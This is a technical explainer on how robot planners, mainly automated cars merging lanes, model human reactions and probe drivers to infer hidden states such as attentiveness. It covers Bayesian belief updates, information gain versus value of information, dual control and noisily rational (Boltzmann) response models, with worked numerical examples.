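# Human response models inside robot information-gathering planners

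## What a probing robot needs to know about people

An automated car has to merge into the next lane, where another car is coming up beside the gap. The other driver will probably slow down and make room if they are paying attention, but probably not if they are looking at a phone. Cameras and radar can accurately measure the other car's position and speed, but not its driver's attention. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) addresses this problem in freeway lane changes, where sensors can measure much of the physical state of traffic accurately, but a driver's intentions and aggressiveness have to be inferred indirectly.

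A self-driving car can estimate another driver's internal state, such as attentiveness, either passively or by probing. In passive estimation, the car drives as it would have anyway and revises its estimate as it observes the other driver. A probe is an action that the planner chooses at least partly because the person's reaction will be informative. For example, the car might drift slightly towards the lane line to see whether the other driver brakes. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that generated such probes in a driving simulator and distinguished attentive from distracted drivers more accurately than passive estimation did.

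The 2018 journal article *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* sets out to replace an older approach that treats human-driven vehicles as moving obstacles, predicting where each one will go and then staying out of its way. The older approach is physically safe, but it makes cars defensive and ignores the fact that other drivers respond to what the automated car does. ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?* recounts a 2009 test in which Google's self-driving car got stuck at a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to come to a full stop, and they never did. Google's engineers later worked on letting the car inch forward and look for an opening. Engineers normally have to craft a manoeuvre like that by hand. A probing planner should calculate it instead, which requires a model of how different people would react.

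### The probing loop

A probing planner runs in a loop. It starts with a belief about the person, chooses an action, observes the reaction and updates the belief for the next round. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) describes much the same cycle for lane merging and for intersections without signals, repeated at every time step. Such planners usually plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step and then plan again, a method called receding-horizon planning or model predictive control.

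The hidden state, written θ, is what the robot cannot observe about the person and needs to learn. For the merging car it has two possible values:

θ ∈ {attentive, distracted}

Other planners use richer versions of θ. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, include people's goals, attention and willingness to cooperate among the things a robot may have to infer, and treat distraction as a matter of degree. Sunberg and Kochenderfer define θ as a set of parameters in a driving model, including the driver's preferred speed and how much weight the driver gives to letting other cars accelerate.

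The response model is the probability of each human reaction u_H, given the situation x, the robot's action u_R and the hidden state:

P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

All of the conditions matter. If people's reactions didn't depend on θ, they would carry no information about it. If they didn't depend on the robot's action u_R, no action would be a better probe than any other in a given situation.

The belief, b(θ), is the robot's probability distribution over the hidden state. After each reaction, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

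b_new(θ) = P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) · b(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(u_H | x, u_R, θ′) · b(θ′)

The robot multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed reaction under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Entropy measures how undecided the belief is:

H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. An even split between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. Sadigh and colleagues reward their planner for an action's information gain, which is the fall in entropy the planner expects from that action. Some planners use a different measure. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) represents the driver's characteristic as a single number with a bell-shaped belief over it, and uses the variance of that belief instead of entropy. Neither quantity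 measures accuracy, so a belief can have very low entropy and still be wrong.

The formal framework for this kind of planning is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which actions change the state of the world and the decision-maker sees that state only through incomplete or noisy observations. An exact solution would itself determine when a probe is worthwhile. But exact solutions are impractical to compute for problems of realistic size, and Sadigh and colleagues note that the usual approximations keep the belief update but give up active information gathering. Planners that probe are attempts to restore it.

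### The merging example in numbers

Suppose the car starts with a belief of 0.5 that the other driver is attentive and 0.5 that the driver is distracted. The car can nudge towards the next lane or stay in its own, and the other driver either brakes or does not. The first two columns of figures give the whole response model, using made-up numbers, and the last two give the resulting beliefs.

| Robot's action | Attentive driver brakes | Distracted driver brakes | Belief in "attentive" if the driver brakes | Belief in "attentive" if not |
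|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Stay in lane | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the car nudges and the driver brakes. The probability that the driver is attentive and brakes is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that the driver is distracted and brakes is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The total probability of braking is therefore 0.55, and the belief that the driver is attentive rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. If the driver does not brake, the corresponding products are 0.05 and 0.40, and the belief falls to 0.05 / 0.45, or 0.11. Entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.68 bits if the driver brakes and to 0.50 bits if not. Not braking is the stronger evidence here because an attentive driver rarely ignores a nudge.

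If the car stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers brake with the same probability, so the two probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule and the belief stays at 0.5 however long the car observes them. In real traffic, ordinary driving does give some evidence of attention, but it can be misleading. In simulation, the passive estimator that Sadigh and colleagues tested sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and attentive drivers for distracted ones.

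Odds are a quicker way to track several nudges in a row. Each time the driver brakes, the odds that the driver is attentive are multiplied by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and each time the driver fails to brake, they are divided by 8. Braking twice gives odds of about 20 to 1, a belief of 0.95. Braking once and then failing to brake gives a belief of 0.36. This assumes that, once θ is fixed, the second reaction does not depend on the first, which is doubtful for real people. Someone who has just braked for a drifting car is likely to be watching it, whatever they were doing before, so a planner that treats the second brake as independent evidence will become confident too quickly.

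Even a robot that knew θ exactly could not be certain of the next reaction, since one attentive driver in ten ignores the nudge. Sunberg and Kochenderfer distinguish epistemic uncertainty about a driver's internal state, which learning can reduce, from the remaining aleatory uncertainty, which no knowledge can remove. Probing helps only with epistemic uncertainty.

The example also assumes that the driver stays attentive or distracted throughout. Sadigh and colleagues and Wang and colleagues assume the same, but drivers can change state, for example by putting down a phone. Hu and Fisac's update has an additional step that accounts for the probability that the hidden state changes between observations. If a driver had a 0.1 chance of switching type in either direction, the probability of 0.82 after a brake would fall to 0.75 before the next nudge.

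As the robot's belief about a person sharpens, each further nudge reveals less. In the lane merges that Wang and colleagues simulated, information gain peaked early and then declined, and their planner shifted from probing to merging without an explicit rule for when to stop. It succeeded in 94.6% of 500 merges and collided in 1.2%. Both vehicles were simulated, so these results demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how human drivers would respond.

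### Two uses of the response model

The planner uses the table twice. Before the car moves, it combines its belief with the response model to predict the results of a nudge: a 0.55 probability of braking, which would lead to a belief of 0.82, and a 0.45 probability of no braking, which would lead to a belief of 0.11. It can use these forecasts to decide whether to nudge, based on either information gain or the value of information, which is the improvement the robot can expect in its own task from deciding after the reaction instead of before it. After the driver reacts, the planner uses the 0.9 and the 0.2 to turn an observed brake into a new belief. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) describes the planning step as layered inference, in which the robot has to predict how people will respond to its action and then assess whether those responses would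 help the estimate.

If the response model is wrong, the planner may therefore choose a nudge that doesn't produce the predicted reaction, and then misinterpret how the person actually reacts.

A designer can use different models for predicting people's reactions and for interpreting them, as Sadigh and colleagues do. For prediction, they assume each type of driver takes the single action that is best by that driver's own standards. For interpretation, they use a looser model in which worse actions are exponentially less likely but still possible. Predicting one reaction per type keeps planning fast, but allowing only one during interpretation would give zero probability to nearly everything people do. The drawback is that the planner evaluates its probes against less noisy reactions than it will encounter on the road.

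A belief update can also leave out the robot's own action. In the update used by Chakravarty and colleagues, the likelihood of an observation depends on the other driver's intent (yielding, merging aggressively, cruising) and on how the driver carries it out, for example by braking gradually or suddenly. Each combination has a fixed Gaussian distribution, and the automated car's control input does not appear in the formula. The car can use such a likelihood to interpret a reaction, but the likelihood does not by itself explain why a nudge should produce a more informative reaction than staying in lane.

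### Four families of response model

A two-by-two table is enough for an example. Real steering and braking vary continuously, in situations that never repeat exactly, so designers need a compact rule that generates the probabilities. Most of the rules in use belong to one of four families:

- A noisily rational model gives every action some probability and makes actions that serve the person better exponentially likelier, with a number β, the rationality coefficient, setting how sharply.
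- A leader-follower model, or Stackelberg model, assumes that the robot commits to an action and the person then makes the best response, the action that maximises the person's own reward given the robot's.
- An equilibrium model assumes that the person and the robot anticipate each other, and looks for a set of strategies from which neither gains by deviating alone.
- A learned predictor is a statistical model, nowadays usually a neural network, that engineers fit to recordings of people's behaviour and that outputs probabilities for their next movements.

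The choice of model depends partly on the encounter. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, recommends equilibrium models where road users negotiate simultaneously and leader-follower models where one of them clearly commits first. A merge could fit either model, depending on who moves when. A second survey, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), suggests that leader-follower models are attractive for any robot that is meant to provoke a reaction, because they include the effect of the robot's action on the person. However, they require solving one optimisation problem nested inside another.

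Not all learned predictors take the robot's next action into account. The planner in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) relies on Motion Transformer, a neural network that predicts several possible trajectories for each surrounding vehicle and gives each trajectory a probability. Its inputs are the past motion of the traffic and the road map, but not the robot's next action, so a predictor like this would need changes before a planner could use it to compare a nudge with staying in lane.

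A model can also combine these families. Hu and Fisac model drivers as noisily rational, and in their highway example they take the values that guide the drivers' choices from an approximate equilibrium of a game between the two cars.

There is some evidence against deriving people's behaviour from rewards alone. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a study of AI assistants in a building game, compared models that pursue a reward near-optimally with models that draw on human data. The purely reward-based models predicted people's actions poorly and built houses faster than the human players did. This result may not apply to a driver with half a second to react, who has less time to plan than someone building a house in a game. The reward-based models were also trained to play well, with no noise fitted to people's mistakes. Still, designers who derive people's reactions from a reward should first check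 those predictions against recorded behaviour.

### A cook with an unknown recipe

Outside driving, a robot can probe people without provoking them, and in the kitchen a probe can even be helpful. When a robot and a person carry an object together, the robot can tilt it slightly and sense which way the person pushes back. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes this and other gentle probes for shared carrying and handovers.

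In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot assists a cook who is making one of 30 dishes. The robot has the list of dishes but does not know which one the cook has in mind, so the recipe is the hidden state, and a uniform belief over it has an entropy of about 4.9 bits. The cook and robot take turns, one action each, starting with the cook. Many recipes begin alike. Salad and stew both call for cucumber, lettuce, tomato and onion, so fetching an onion is about equally probable under either recipe and does not help the robot tell them apart, as with staying in lane in the merging table. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), which deals with people who switch goals partway through a task, gives the general rule that actions reveal little if they help nearly every remaining goal or none of them, and narrow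 the belief if they help only a few.

So the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients itself. Once they are on the counter, the cook has to do something specific, such as putting the kale in the pan or the bowl, and the robot observes which.

The response model here is a bank of action sequences for each recipe, covering the different orders in which a person might reasonably do the steps. There were too many sequences to look up individually, so the team trained a neural network on 300,000 of them to convert a series of actions into probabilities over recipes. It picked the right recipe for 83.86% of the sequences held back for validation. Like the 2016 driving planner, this planner used a different model to predict actions than to interpret them. It based its predictions on a count of which actions tend to follow which, and explored only the five most likely at each step.

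In simulation, a meal took an average of 18.7 steps if none were wasted. With Ghose and colleagues' robot, cook and robot together needed 0.70 extra steps. They needed 11.0 extra with a robot that updated its belief but did not steer the cook towards revealing choices, and 7.02 extra with one adapted from Sadigh and colleagues' information-gain method. The 7.02 is more surprising, because that robot also chose actions for what they would reveal. Ghose and colleagues attribute its poor result to early actions that were too specific to be useful if its guess was wrong. In one case study, for example, it fetched an onion when the cook was making a smoothie. The simulated cooks followed sequences from the same recipe structures that defined the robot's model, which is about as favourable a test as a response model can get. The physical robot appeared only in two case studies, with one of the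 researchers as the cook.

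## Computing what a probe is worth

A planner can score a probe by its information gain, measured in bits, or by its value of information, measured in the units of the robot's own task. An action can score well on one measure and badly on the other, so the choice of measure matters.

### Information gain

The information gain of a robot action is the entropy of the present belief minus the average entropy of the beliefs that could follow it:

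IG(u_R) = H(b) − Σ_{u_H} P(u_H | x, u_R) · H(b after u_H)

Here P(u_H | x, u_R) = Σ_θ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) is the overall probability of each reaction. For the nudge in the merging example, the average entropy after the reaction is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.60 bits. The belief started with 1 bit of entropy, so the nudge has an information gain of 0.40 bits. Staying in lane never changes the belief, so its gain is 0.

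A second calculation gives the same number without updating the robot's beliefs. It starts with the entropy of the driver's reaction (0.99 bits for a 0.55 chance of braking) and subtracts the average entropy that would remain if the robot knew the driver's type (0.47 bits for attentive, 0.72 for distracted, 0.60 on average). This version shows more clearly that a good probe produces reactions that differ between types but are predictable within each type. If a manoeuvre is so startling that everyone reacts erratically, the reactions vary widely but the robot learns very little from them.

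Information gain is an average over the driver's possible reactions, so a single reaction can leave the robot less certain than before. If the belief in "attentive" starts at 0.9 and the driver ignores the nudge, it falls to 0.53, and entropy rises from 0.47 bits to almost 1. The average belief after a probe, however, always equals the belief before it. In the original example, 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 gives 0.5 again, so a planner that forecast only the average belief would assign no benefit to any probe.

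Statisticians call this kind of calculation optimal experimental design. In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) describe its general form. An experimenter chooses a design, a model gives the probability of each outcome for each value of the unknown parameters, and the experimenter uses Bayes' rule to update the prior over those parameters. They single out a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley as an early source of the now-popular information-based criteria. For the car, the nudge is the design and the driver's reaction is the outcome. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk also assume that the prior doesn't depend on the design. This assumption fits people badly, because a nudge may make a distracted driver look up, changing the attentiveness the robot was trying to measure.

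### Why reactions must depend on the robot's action

Suppose a response model does not depend on the robot's action, so that P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) = P(u_H | x, θ) for every u_R. Then the overall probability of each human reaction, and the belief that Bayes' rule produces after it, are the same for every robot action. The information gain is therefore also the same for every action. Adding it to the scores cannot change which action scores best, so it never leads the planner to probe.

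The expected information gain can be the same for every robot action without being zero. If attentive drivers braked 30% of the time and distracted drivers 10%, whatever the robot car did, each observation would provide about 0.05 bits of information about the driver's attentiveness. The robot would learn by watching, but its choice of action would not affect how quickly it learned.

A human's response can depend on the robot's actions indirectly, over several steps. Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, model a driver whose acceleration depends on the positions and speeds of the two cars, but not directly on the robot's current control input. The driver cruises until the robot's car comes within a set distance. A cautious driver then drops below the robot's speed, and an aggressive one goes above it. A planner using this model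 would find every action equally informative if it looked only one reaction ahead, but by looking further it can find that closing the distance triggers a reaction that distinguishes the two types. A check for action-dependence in a response model should therefore vary the robot's whole planned trajectory as well as its next input.

### Value of information

The merging car gets a reward of 10 for merging in front of an attentive driver, −30 for merging in front of a distracted one, and 0 for waiting. With a belief of 0.5 that the driver is attentive, merging has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so without a probe the car waits and gets 0.

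With a probe, it can merge if the driver brakes and wait otherwise. The driver is attentive and brakes with probability 0.45, and is distracted and brakes with probability 0.10, so this plan is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.10 × 30 = 1.5. Subtracting what the robot could expect without the probe gives the value of information:

VoI(u_R) = Σ_{u_H} P(u_H | x, u_R) · max_a E[payoff of a | b after u_H] − max_a E[payoff of a | b]

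Here a is the later choice between merging and waiting. The nudge has a value of 1.5, so it is worth making if its total penalty in time, discomfort and risk is less than 1.5.

If the −30 becomes −100, the nudge still yields 0.40 bits because the response model is the same. But merging after a brake is now worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.10 × 100 = −5.5, so the robot waits whether or not the driver brakes. Because no reaction changes its decision, the probe is worth nothing. The robot would need a belief above 0.91 to merge, and one brake raises it only to 0.82.

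The two measures also come apart when the payoffs stay fixed and the starting belief varies. With −30 restored:

| Starting belief in "attentive" | Information gain of a nudge (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 1.50 |

A probe yields nearly the same number of bits at a belief of 0.30 as at 0.75, but it is worth more at 0.75. There the robot is exactly undecided between merging and waiting, and the person's reaction determines which it does. At 0.30 the robot would be too doubtful to merge even if the person braked, so the probe cannot change its decision. The value of information is therefore highest when the robot is unsure what to do, rather than when it is unsure about the person, which is when information gain is highest.

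These figures leave out any direct effect of the nudge on traffic, such as opening a gap. They also depend on the 0.9 and the 0.2 in the response model being right.

### Explicit dual control: paying the robot for bits

Control engineers call the general problem dual control, a name that goes back to work by A. A. Feldbaum in 1960. The explicit approach adds a learning term to the planner's objective:

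score(u_R) = expected task payoff + λ · IG(u_R)

The weight λ sets how many points of task payoff one bit of information is worth. Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 driving planner uses such a weight, as does the planner that Chakravarty and colleagues published in 2026, which scores each control by the entropy it expects to remain afterwards. The sign in the 2026 paper is worth checking before implementing the planner, because the paper prints the term as minus λ times the expected entropy and describes minimising that term, which would favour actions that leave the car more uncertain.

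Explicit planners are comparatively easy to write and solve, but their weakness is the weight λ. If the penalty for a nudge is 0.5 points, the merging planner will nudge whenever λ is above about 1.3, whether the penalty for a bad merge is 30 or 100, even though a single nudge is worth 1.5 in one case and nothing in the other. No fixed λ can fix this, because matching the value of information in the table would require a λ of 3.8 at a belief of 0.50, 16.6 at 0.75 and 0 at 0.30. Hu and Fisac warn that tuning λ is difficult and can make performance inconsistent.

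In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that a weighted term may keep the robot exploring after exploration has stopped helping. They replace the weight with a budget. At each replanning step, their system generates candidate exploratory manoeuvres, each with a backup policy for carrying on without exploring. It discards the pairs it cannot verify as safe and those that would take the total cost over the budget, then picks the most informative of the rest. If none remain, the robot continues with its current plan. Setting a budget in the units of the task is easier than deciding how much a bit of information is worth, but a designer still has to choose it. They tested the system on a quadrotor with unknown drag and a racing car with unknown tyre friction, and they assume that the unknown quantities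 stay constant, which is not true of people's attention.

### Implicit dual control: planning over future beliefs

The implicit approach has no learning term. It treats the belief as part of the state and plans over both, using the Bellman recursion, which defines the best achievable cost from now on in terms of the best achievable cost one step later:

V_k(x, b) = min over u_R of { ℓ(x, u_R) + E[ V_{k+1}(x′, b′) ] }

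Here ℓ is the immediate cost of the action, x′ is the next physical state, and b′ is the belief after the person's next reaction. Because b′ appears inside the recursion, sharpening the belief lowers an action's total cost only through the later decisions it improves.

The −100 case shows what this adds. The robot can nudge up to twice, losing 0.5 points each time, and the values here are payoffs instead of costs, worked out backwards from the last step. After two brakes the belief is 0.95 and merging is worth 4.8. After one brake the belief is 0.82, so merging would lose 10 on average, while waiting is worth 0. A second nudge has a 0.77 chance of producing another brake, so it is worth 0.77 × 4.8 − 0.5 = 3.2. The first nudge has a 0.55 chance of producing a brake, so it is worth 0.55 × 3.2 − 0.5, or about 1.3. The robot should therefore nudge, even though one nudge on its own has no value.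 However, 1.3 is too high if the first nudge has already alerted the driver.

Exact solutions are impractical for real driving because each future belief depends on the robot's earlier actions and the person's reactions to them, and dividing the belief space into a grid makes the computation grow exponentially. All practical implicit planners are therefore approximations, though some have a guaranteed limit on the resulting loss. For example, Wang and colleagues bound the expected difference in cost between their planner and a controller that knows the hidden state. Their bound depends on the remaining ambiguity and the solver's error.

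### Hu and Fisac's method step by step

Hu and Fisac made the recursion small enough for an ordinary optimiser. In their highway example, a driver's action is a weighted mix of two noisily rational policies, one for a focused driver, who makes room for the robot, and one for a distracted driver, who does not. The hidden state consists of these weights and the driver's preference for the left or right lane. In a second example, with a pedestrian at a crossing, the person's way of reasoning about the robot replaces the lane preference.

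They begin by replacing each policy's distribution over actions with a Gaussian. The bell curve is centred on the action that is best for the person, and its width depends on how quickly the person's value Q falls away on either side:

mean μ = argmax Q, covariance Σ = −(∇²Q)⁻¹ at μ

The curve is narrow when small deviations would leave the driver much worse off. This form comes from the journal version of the work, *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023); the signs in the 2022 paper are inconsistent. The approximation keeps only one peak per policy, so if a driver is equally likely to brake hard or speed up, the Gaussian covers one of those options and misses the other.

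With Gaussian reactions, the planner can update its belief about the weights by formula instead of by numerical integration. One obstacle remains, since the noise in the reaction also depends on the unknown weights, and Hu and Fisac get round it by plugging in an estimate of them. In the simplest case, with one weight θ and a reaction equal to θ · μ(x, u_R) plus noise, the standard update is

1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + μ(x, u_R)² / noise variance

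The robot's action affects the update through μ. Suppose the initial variance is 5, the noise variance is 1, and a focused driver would brake at 2 m/s² if nudged but at only 0.2 m/s² if the robot stayed in lane. Observing the driver's reaction to a nudge cuts the variance to 0.24, while observing the driver without one leaves it at 4.2. The 2022 paper's printed formula adds variances instead of their inverses. That would make the robot less certain with every observation, so an implementer should use the inverse form.

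Hu and Fisac then build a scenario tree whose root is the current state and belief. Each branch is one sampled combination of lane preference, weights and noise. They draw the random samples in advance, then shift and stretch them according to the belief and the robot's planned action. As the optimiser adjusts the action, the predicted reactions, later beliefs and branch probabilities change too. Earlier scenario-tree planners for human-robot interaction had fixed branches, so they could adapt to what a person did but gained nothing from provoking a response.

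With four branches at every node, a tree has 16 scenarios after two steps and 4,096 after six. Hu and Fisac therefore branch only for a few learning steps and follow them with exploitation steps, in which each scenario continues without branching and the robot learns nothing more from reactions. Their illustration has two learning steps and four exploitation steps. This limits the tree's size, but the planner ignores anything it could learn later. In the −100 example, a tree with a single learning step would miss the value of nudging twice.

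The optimiser then chooses one robot action for every node where the robot still has a decision to make, minimising the probability-weighted cost over the whole tree. The robot carries out only the root action, then replans. Hu and Fisac prove that the resulting policy has a dual control effect, meaning that the robot's action can change the variance or entropy of its future belief. This guarantee is modest, because a small sampled tree may not balance learning against the task optimally, as the exact recursion does.

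### What the simulations found

Hu and Fisac compared their implicit planner with an explicit one and three that did not probe. All five used the same driving costs and the same inference about the person. They ran 100 trials for each setting of each planner, varying settings such as the weight on avoiding collisions. The implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at its least cautious setting. The explicit planner also kept collisions low, but its driving cost was consistently higher.

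Two runs show where the benefit came from. In one, the implicit planner approached the other car along the middle of the road, which helped it work out the driver's lane preference. When the preference switched after 6 seconds, the robot turned sharply and avoided a crash, while all three non-probing planners collided. In the other, it overtook in 6 seconds, while a game-based planner spent the full 10 seconds stuck behind a driver who would have made room.

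A collision rate near 15% would be unacceptable on a road, so the comparison between planners is more useful than the absolute figure. The test also favored the planner, because the simulated people followed the same type of game solution that the planner used to derive its response model for drivers.

The method also did not run in real time. The simulation required a decision every 0.2 seconds, but with one person the implicit planner took 0.478 seconds per decision and the explicit planner took 0.481. A comparable non-probing tree took 0.184 seconds. With three people, the implicit planner took about 4 seconds.

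### What later work has changed

Qi and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2025, with 600 simulated ramp merges per planner. Half of the other drivers were cautious and half aggressive. None of the planners collided.

| Planner | Average driving cost | Merges in front of the other car | Average computation per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts reactions, does not probe | 109.7 | 24.6% | 0.43 s |
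| Explicit dual control | 80.6 | 47.3% | 0.43 s |
| Implicit dual control | 68.9 | 43.0% | 1.15 s |
| Switches between planners | 72.3 | 44.8% | 0.31 s |

Qi and colleagues attribute the explicit planner's higher cost to unnecessary probing. However, that planner's learning term was a hand-made bonus for getting close to the other car, scaled by how undecided the belief was, rather than information gain. Also, only the implicit planner weighted its branches by probability, so the 11.7-point gap has more than one possible cause. The bonus takes little computation, which probably also explains the difference in computing times. Hu and Fisac's explicit planner calculated entropies from future beliefs and was no faster than the implicit one.

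The switching planner uses a neural network to choose between a simple worst-case controller, the non-probing tree and the implicit planner. It used the implicit planner in only 1.4% of steps. This saves a lot of computation on average, but the slow steps occur when the robot is probing, and a car must meet its computation deadline in those steps too.

Heavier traffic makes the problem harder. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, extended implicit dual control to several lanes and up to five other vehicles. Their planner must also choose a lane and decide whether to pass or follow each vehicle, which adds 819 integer variables to each highway problem. A neural network trained on solved examples fixes about three quarters of these decisions in advance. This makes solving 2.5 times faster on average, but it still takes around 0.3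 to 0.65 seconds, longer than the required 0.2 seconds. The other vehicles in the highway tests followed the planner's own response model, which assumes that they react to the robot and ignore one another.

Knaup, D'sa and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion*, reached real-time speed, making ten decisions a second on a small onboard computer. Their planner replaces the branching tree with a single forecast belief for each plan. It computes that belief by checking how well each of a set of sampled driving styles fits the average predicted motion. This shortcut can miss what a probe would reveal. If there were only two equally likely types, and their reactions lay equally far on either side of the average, the average would fit both equally well and the forecast belief would not change. Sampling from a continuous range of styles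 avoids that extreme case, but the forecast is still biased towards drivers near the average.

The experiment tested the planner on small model cars, with two cars in the traffic lane, only one of which would yield. The robot had about 15 metres to find out which one. It merged in all 12 trials, after 4.3 metres on average, while a version without active learning merged in 7 of 12. A person controlled the yielding car's following distance, so its behaviour did not come from the planner's model. But that person was told to open a gap if and only if the robot tried to merge in front, which made the reaction far more dependable than an ordinary driver's.

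A probe can be unsafe even when it is planned quickly. Hu and colleagues added a safety filter, which overrides the planner when a collision is imminent, and tested it on one-tenth-scale cars. A planner that probed but ignored the filter drove aggressively enough to trigger emergency overrides. One that anticipated the filter but did not probe drove too cautiously to overtake. A planner that did both overtook without triggering overrides. However, the published illustration compares single trials, and the other car was a robot programmed to make way.

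## Modelling the person as noisily rational

The braking probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 in the merging example were made up. A noisily rational model derives such numbers from what each type of driver wants. It gives every reaction a reward to the person, R_H, and turns the rewards into probabilities:

P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) = exp(β · R_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ)) / Σ_u exp(β · R_H(x, u_R, u; θ))

The sum runs over all possible reactions, so the probabilities add up to one. When the rationality coefficient β is 0, all reactions are equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best one. Roboticists call this the Boltzmann model, after a formula of the same form in physics. If a reaction has consequences over several steps, they replace the immediate reward with a Q-value, the total reward the person can expect from that reaction.

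Three arguments lead to this formula. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a psychological axiom of R. Duncan Luce, under which people choose each option in proportion to its desirability. Making desirability the exponential of reward gives the Boltzmann model. Economists derive the same formula, called a logit or quantal response, by assuming that people pick the best option but misjudge each reward by a random amount. The third argument is that the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given average reward, so it assumes nothing about people beyond their average reward.

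The model is also convenient because it gives every reaction some probability, so one odd reaction cannot rule out a hypothesis for good. If the reward changes smoothly with the robot's action, so do the probabilities, and a gradient-based optimiser can adjust a nudge to make it more informative. The reward can also be used to predict reactions in traffic situations that nobody has recorded.

But the model puts all the randomness into the person's choice and none into what they know. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know exactly what every action is worth. The model therefore leaves out mistakes that come from false beliefs, such as a driver misjudging the size of a gap.

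### How β sets the price of a probe

Suppose that after a nudge, braking is worth 2 units more than not braking to an attentive driver and 1 unit less to a distracted one. With two options, the probability of braking is 1 / (1 + exp(−β · difference)), where the difference is the value of braking minus the value of not braking. As before, the belief starts at 0.5, and merging is worth 10 in front of an attentive driver and −30 in front of a distracted one. The last column shows a more forceful probe, a hard cut-in that even a distracted driver can hardly miss, after which braking is worth 6 units more than not braking to an attentive driver and 1 unit more to a distracted one.

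| β | Attentive driver brakes after nudge | Distracted driver brakes after nudge | Belief in "attentive" after a brake | Information gain of nudge (bits) | Value of information of nudge | Information gain of cut-in (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 4.73 | 0.01 |

The drivers want the same things in every row, but the nudge goes from worthless to very valuable. The car needs a belief above 0.75 to merge, and a brake raises it that far only if β is above about 0.91. If a nudge lowers the car's score by 0.5 points, the planner will nudge at β = 4 but not at β = 1. The choice of β therefore largely determines whether the robot probes at all, even if the designer makes it out of habit.

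β also affects which probe is best. The cut-in is more informative than the nudge at β = 0.25 and much less informative at β = 4, because by then nearly everyone brakes for it. With perfectly rational drivers it would reveal nothing. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove a general version of this. In their example, one action has an unknown positive reward and the other has a reward of zero. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, whatever its reward, whereas a Boltzmann person takes it more often the more it is worth. The proof assumes that the observer knows those frequencies, though, and a robot that sees one or two reactions learns far less.

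Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found a similar reversal when a robot could choose what kind of feedback to request. Asking people to compare two options was more informative than asking for a demonstration when people were very noisy, but less informative at higher values of β.

### Fitting the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward from behaviour. The designer first chooses features φ, measurable quantities that the person might care about, and writes the reward as a weighted sum, w_θ · φ(x, u_R, u_H), with separate weights for each type of person. In a merging simulation, Chan and colleagues used deviation from a target speed, distances from the lane centres and a smooth penalty for coming close to another car. At least one feature has to involve the robot's car, or the fitted model of the person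 will never react to it.

The next step is to record people whose hidden state is known. For instance, the designer could ask some participants in a driving simulator to type messages while they drive. Staged distraction may differ from real distraction, and any difference will affect the fitted weights.

The designer then finds the weights that make the recorded reactions most probable, by maximising the sum of their log-probabilities. The gradient of that sum has a simple form:

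β · Σ_i [ φ(observed reaction i) − average φ predicted by the model in situation i ]

The fit raises a feature's weight when people show more of that feature than the model predicts, and stops adjusting it when the two match. Suppose drivers have only two possible reactions, and attentive drivers brake after 88 of 100 nudges. Then β times the fitted advantage of braking is ln(88/12), or about 2. The standard error is about 0.3, so even after 100 nudges the true braking probability could plausibly be between roughly 0.80 and 0.93.

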